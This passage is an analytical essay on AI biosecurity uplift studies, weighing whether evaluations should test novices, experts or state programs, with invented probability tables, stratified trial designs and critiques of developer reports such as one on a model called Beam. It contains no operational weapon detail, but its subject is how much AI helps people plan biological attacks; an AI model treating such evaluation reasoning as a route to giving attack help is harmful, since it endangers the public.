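Righetti's model includes about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, about 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and about 200 million others. Given these numbers, a developer with money for one study could reasonably spend it on novices.

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models the trade-off between the number of potential attackers and their ability. An attacker must get through a series of independent steps. Powerful actors are more likely to pass each one, but weak actors greatly outnumber them. If an attack does happen, a powerful actor is still likely to be behind it, but as the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely source.

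To see why in a simpler case with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of succeeding at each step, and 10 strong actors each have a 90% chance.

| Number of steps | Expected successes by weak actors | Expected successes by strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 |

Strong actors are the main danger when there are five steps, even though there are a thousand times fewer of them, but they hardly matter when there is only one. Which class to study therefore depends on the number of steps as well as the number of actors, and AI may be changing the number of steps. If an AI model removes whole steps, the danger could move from strong actors to weak ones within a few model generations, and we could detect the change only by measuring each class separately. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which they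 were not for Aum or Iraq.

Some critics of novice trials argue that uplift comes first for experts, because they can discard a model's mistakes, so measuring it in experts gives earlier warning. By the time an untrained person can finish a difficult project with a model's help, the same abilities may have been getting partly trained people past their particular obstacles for a year or more. These critics also point out that Aum's biologists and the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters were not novices.

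The early-warning argument is plausible, and it fits the hacking cases, where the people who gained most seem to have had some skill already. But it may not hold generally, since novices were making large gains on written questions with models from early 2025. Experts may also show little uplift because they had little left to learn, in which case testing them would give poor warning of abilities they already had. Any warning might also be short. Four new frontier models appeared during Active Site's trial, so an ability that reached experts one model generation before novices might give only a few months' notice. Early warning is a good reason to test trained people as well as novices, but it does not justify dropping the novices.

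### Are experts too varied and too few to test?

Novices are fairly similar, at least in what they do not know, but experts vary more. A scientist three years past a doctorate and a professor with twenty years in virology are both experts, but they would start the same task with very different levels of knowledge. In a small trial, one strong or weak expert can change the result.

Experts are also expensive. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, in fields from biosecurity to education. One interviewee had recruited law students because practising lawyers' time cost too much. The studies discussed in the interviews had a median of 110 participants. If a study of that size covered four classes of actor, with and without AI, it would have eight groups of about 14 people each.

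Critics of novice trials have published a design that compares each expert with themselves, to keep differences between experts from being mistaken for an effect of AI. Every participant does one task with AI and a different task of similar difficulty without it, and half of them start with AI so that practice does not favour either condition. Suppose one expert needs 10 days unaided and 8 with AI, while another needs 30 days unaided and 24 with AI. If the first were in the AI group and the second in the comparison group, AI would appear to save 22 days. If they swapped places, it would appear to add 14 days. Comparing each expert with themselves shows a saving of 20% for both.

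This method has its own limitations. Two tasks are never exactly equal in difficulty, and what someone learns from a model in the first task may help them in the second, which they are supposed to do without it. The results from a handful of people still can't represent a whole profession.

Studies of novices can also have small samples. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial that tested whether an AI model called Beam helped novices plan a biological attack more than an existing model, Kimi K3, did. The sample was small, one result was far from the rest, and the results were not statistically significant. The report still concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, which such a sample can't establish. If developers are willing to use weak evidence about novices, it is a poor reason to skip studies of experts that their evidence would be weak too.

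Some definitions of uplift exclude experts. Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the pilot at Los Alamos, define "real uplift" as AI raising a naïve actor's practical skills to competence at a complex technical task. A specialist who is already competent cannot get real uplift by this definition, even if AI lets them finish in a tenth of the time. The definition suits a study of whether AI creates new threats, but it would be misleading to take a finding of "no real uplift" as reassurance about people who were already a threat.

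The differences among experts are also a reason against using a single figure for everyone. If experts vary too much for an average to describe them, an average that also includes undergraduates will not describe them either.

### What happens when classes blur?

Any boundary between classes will put similar actors on different sides. Righetti's "lone wolf" category covers up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, so it includes the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters and excludes Aum. A sixth member would move a group out of the category without making it much more capable. If actors were classed by skill, al-Qaeda would have changed class when it replaced its microbiologist with a man who had much less training, even though its leaders and money stayed the same.

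Studies also use "novice" and "non-expert" for different groups, so a reader might think that the studies are about the same people when they aren't. Most of Active Site's novices were undergraduates, and half of the participants came from the biological sciences. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* uses "novice" for someone with less than undergraduate-level biological knowledge and only basic facilities at home, which would exclude many of Active Site's participants. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) deliberately studies people with low skill, excluding those with none and those with medium or high skill.

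To deal with blurring between classes, Zhang describes an actor by separate attributes and derives the classes from them. A group that recruits a specialist then gains prior knowledge, while its money, infrastructure and time stay the same. This makes the blurring easier to see, because readers can tell which attribute changed. Readers who define "novice" differently can also decide whether a result applies to the people they have in mind.

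Developers' policies often omit much of the detail about the actor. Zhang examined twelve policies and found that at least three, from Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia, described no particular actor for either biological or cyber misuse. By contrast, the AI company Magic described a talented attacker with an undergraduate's knowledge of computer science, three months and $1 million to spend on computing. An evaluator could choose participants, a time limit and a budget to match that description, but not to match "a determined actor", a phrase in another company's policy.

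Zhang's detailed profiles use six attributes, five with five tiers and one with four, which gives 12,500 combinations. No developer could test more than a few, so somebody still has to choose which profiles matter, and that choice will be as open to argument as the choice of classes was. The advantage of profiles is that others can see the choice and object to it.

### Can anyone test a state?

No government will lend its weapons scientists to a developer's trial. Even if one lent a few, the trial could not reproduce a state program's secrecy, its rivalries or a leader who punishes bad news. These conditions determined much of what happened in the Soviet and Iraqi programs, so the trial would leave out a large part of what made those programs succeed or fail.

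Paskov and colleagues point out that researchers cannot recruit the malicious people they most want to know about, so they use students, professionals or specialists with different motives and constraints. This problem affects every class of actor to some degree. When an undergraduate stands in for a terrorist, the result depends on how good a substitute the student is. Experienced scientists in a well-equipped laboratory would be better substitutes for a state program's staff than novices are, though still imperfect. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's proposal to follow working scientists who use AI would produce evidence about experienced scientists without asking anyone to work on a weapon.

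Estimates of uplift for states still deserve less confidence than those for the other classes. A trial might show that AI saves skilled teams a third of their time, but whether a real program would keep that saving depends on how it is managed, which only intelligence agencies and historians are likely to learn. An evaluator could reasonably report that uplift for states is unknown. Using the novices' figure instead would wrongly imply that uplift for states had been measured.

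Attention to individuals may have widened that gap. Al Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who works at a British think tank. They welcome AI companies' work on pandemics but say the focus on lone attackers leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

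### What if AI does the work itself?

The user's skill will matter less as models do more of a project unaided, and this is already happening with written work. Plans that Claude Mythos Preview wrote alone had about as many critical mistakes as plans it wrote with a PhD biologist. If anyone can get the model's best work just by asking, a study of the model alone might replace separate studies of its users.

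AI may also make laboratory work less of a barrier. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes BioMARS, a system in which AI agents control a two-armed robot. It grew cells with results comparable to manual work and could detect errors in its own procedure. A novice with such a robot might not need to learn cell culture. The same review predicts that the barrier of physical work will fall as automated laboratories mature.

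Uplift would still differ between classes because their baselines would differ. In the earlier invented example, novices succeed 0.1% of the time without AI and expert teams succeed 20% of the time. If a future model gave everyone a 50% chance of success, the risk ratio would be 500 for novices and 2.5 for expert teams, and the absolute gains would be about 50 and 30 percentage points. A single figure for uplift would then be more misleading than it is now.

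A single figure for success with AI, however, would describe both classes exactly, which supports the case for using one figure. If models reached this point, an evaluator could judge what an attacker could do without knowing how much biology the attacker knew. Novices would also become the main danger because there are so many of them, with 500 successes to the expert teams' 5, unless each expert success did more than 100 times as much harm as a novice one.

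Even if the classes had equal skill, they would still have to own the robot, buy the materials and avoid the police, all of which a state can do more easily than a student. Skill at using AI, which Zhang's taxonomy separates from knowledge of the field, may also take on some of the importance that skill in biology has now. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for a person who had never used a chatbot, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about chatbots. A computer scientist with no training in biology could then gain more than a biologist who rarely uses AI, and classes based on biology degrees would rank them in the wrong order.

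This matters soonest in hacking, because hacking needs no laboratory. In the published trials of laboratory work, people still failed for practical reasons, though those trials used models that are now more than a year old.

### Published ways to measure by class

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* makes the most direct published recommendation, which is that evaluations should report uplift separately for different groups of users and levels of expertise, and should not extend a result from one population to another. It also recommends measuring uplift separately for finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from failure. The two recommendations support each other, because if novices gain mostly in finding information and specialists in recovering from failure, a single score for each class would hide that difference.

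Stratified sampling is one established way to keep classes of actor separate. Researchers sort people by skill or experience before the trial, then randomly assign those at each level to the AI group or the comparison group. Both groups then contain the same mix of levels, and the researchers can report a result for each level. Paskov and colleagues list this among the methods researchers use to deal with differences in skill with AI. Critics of novice trials suggest stratifying experts by degree and years of professional experience.

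Stratifying a trial by class can reveal a difference between classes, but it does not add the participants needed to measure that difference well. In a trial divided equally between two classes, the margin of error for the difference in uplift is about twice that for the overall uplift. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect would therefore take about four times as many people as detecting the overall effect. Active Site's trial, with 153 participants, would have missed a doubling of the odds of success about two times in three, so a trial of the same size with several classes would probably find no significant difference between them even if the classes differed.

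Zhang proposes that developers write down the actor's profile before an evaluation starts, much as medical researchers and economists publish their analysis plans in advance. A developer that had done this could not present a study of biologists with doctorates as evidence about novices, or the reverse, depending on which made its model look safer. This takes little effort, and it would improve even a study that covers only one class of actor.

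Researchers can also choose an actor because the result will persuade people. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says it used a novice attacker and a single pathogen to give the most convincing evidence to the widest range of interested parties. That is a sensible aim for a study with few participants, and the report acknowledges that the result may not apply to other threats. But the actor who makes the test most convincing may not be the one who gains most from the model.

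GovAI's study is an example of analysing one kind of actor separately. Righetti, who also wrote METR's account of the 2025 trial, considered only lone attackers, or very small groups, who try to start an epidemic. He divided them into people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with other scientific degrees and everyone else, and gave each group its own baseline and expected benefit from AI. He then asked six subject-matter experts and five experienced forecasters for their own estimates. Critics can therefore say which assumption they reject and which group it concerns.

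Righetti chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves AI more room to make a difference. But the actors with the most room to improve may not improve the most. In the invented example above, novices had almost all of the possible gain still ahead of them, yet each expert team's chance of success rose fifty times as much as a novice's. Righetti says that anthrax attacks and misuse by states need separate analysis, and that his estimate may be better understood as a lower bound on the total biological risk.
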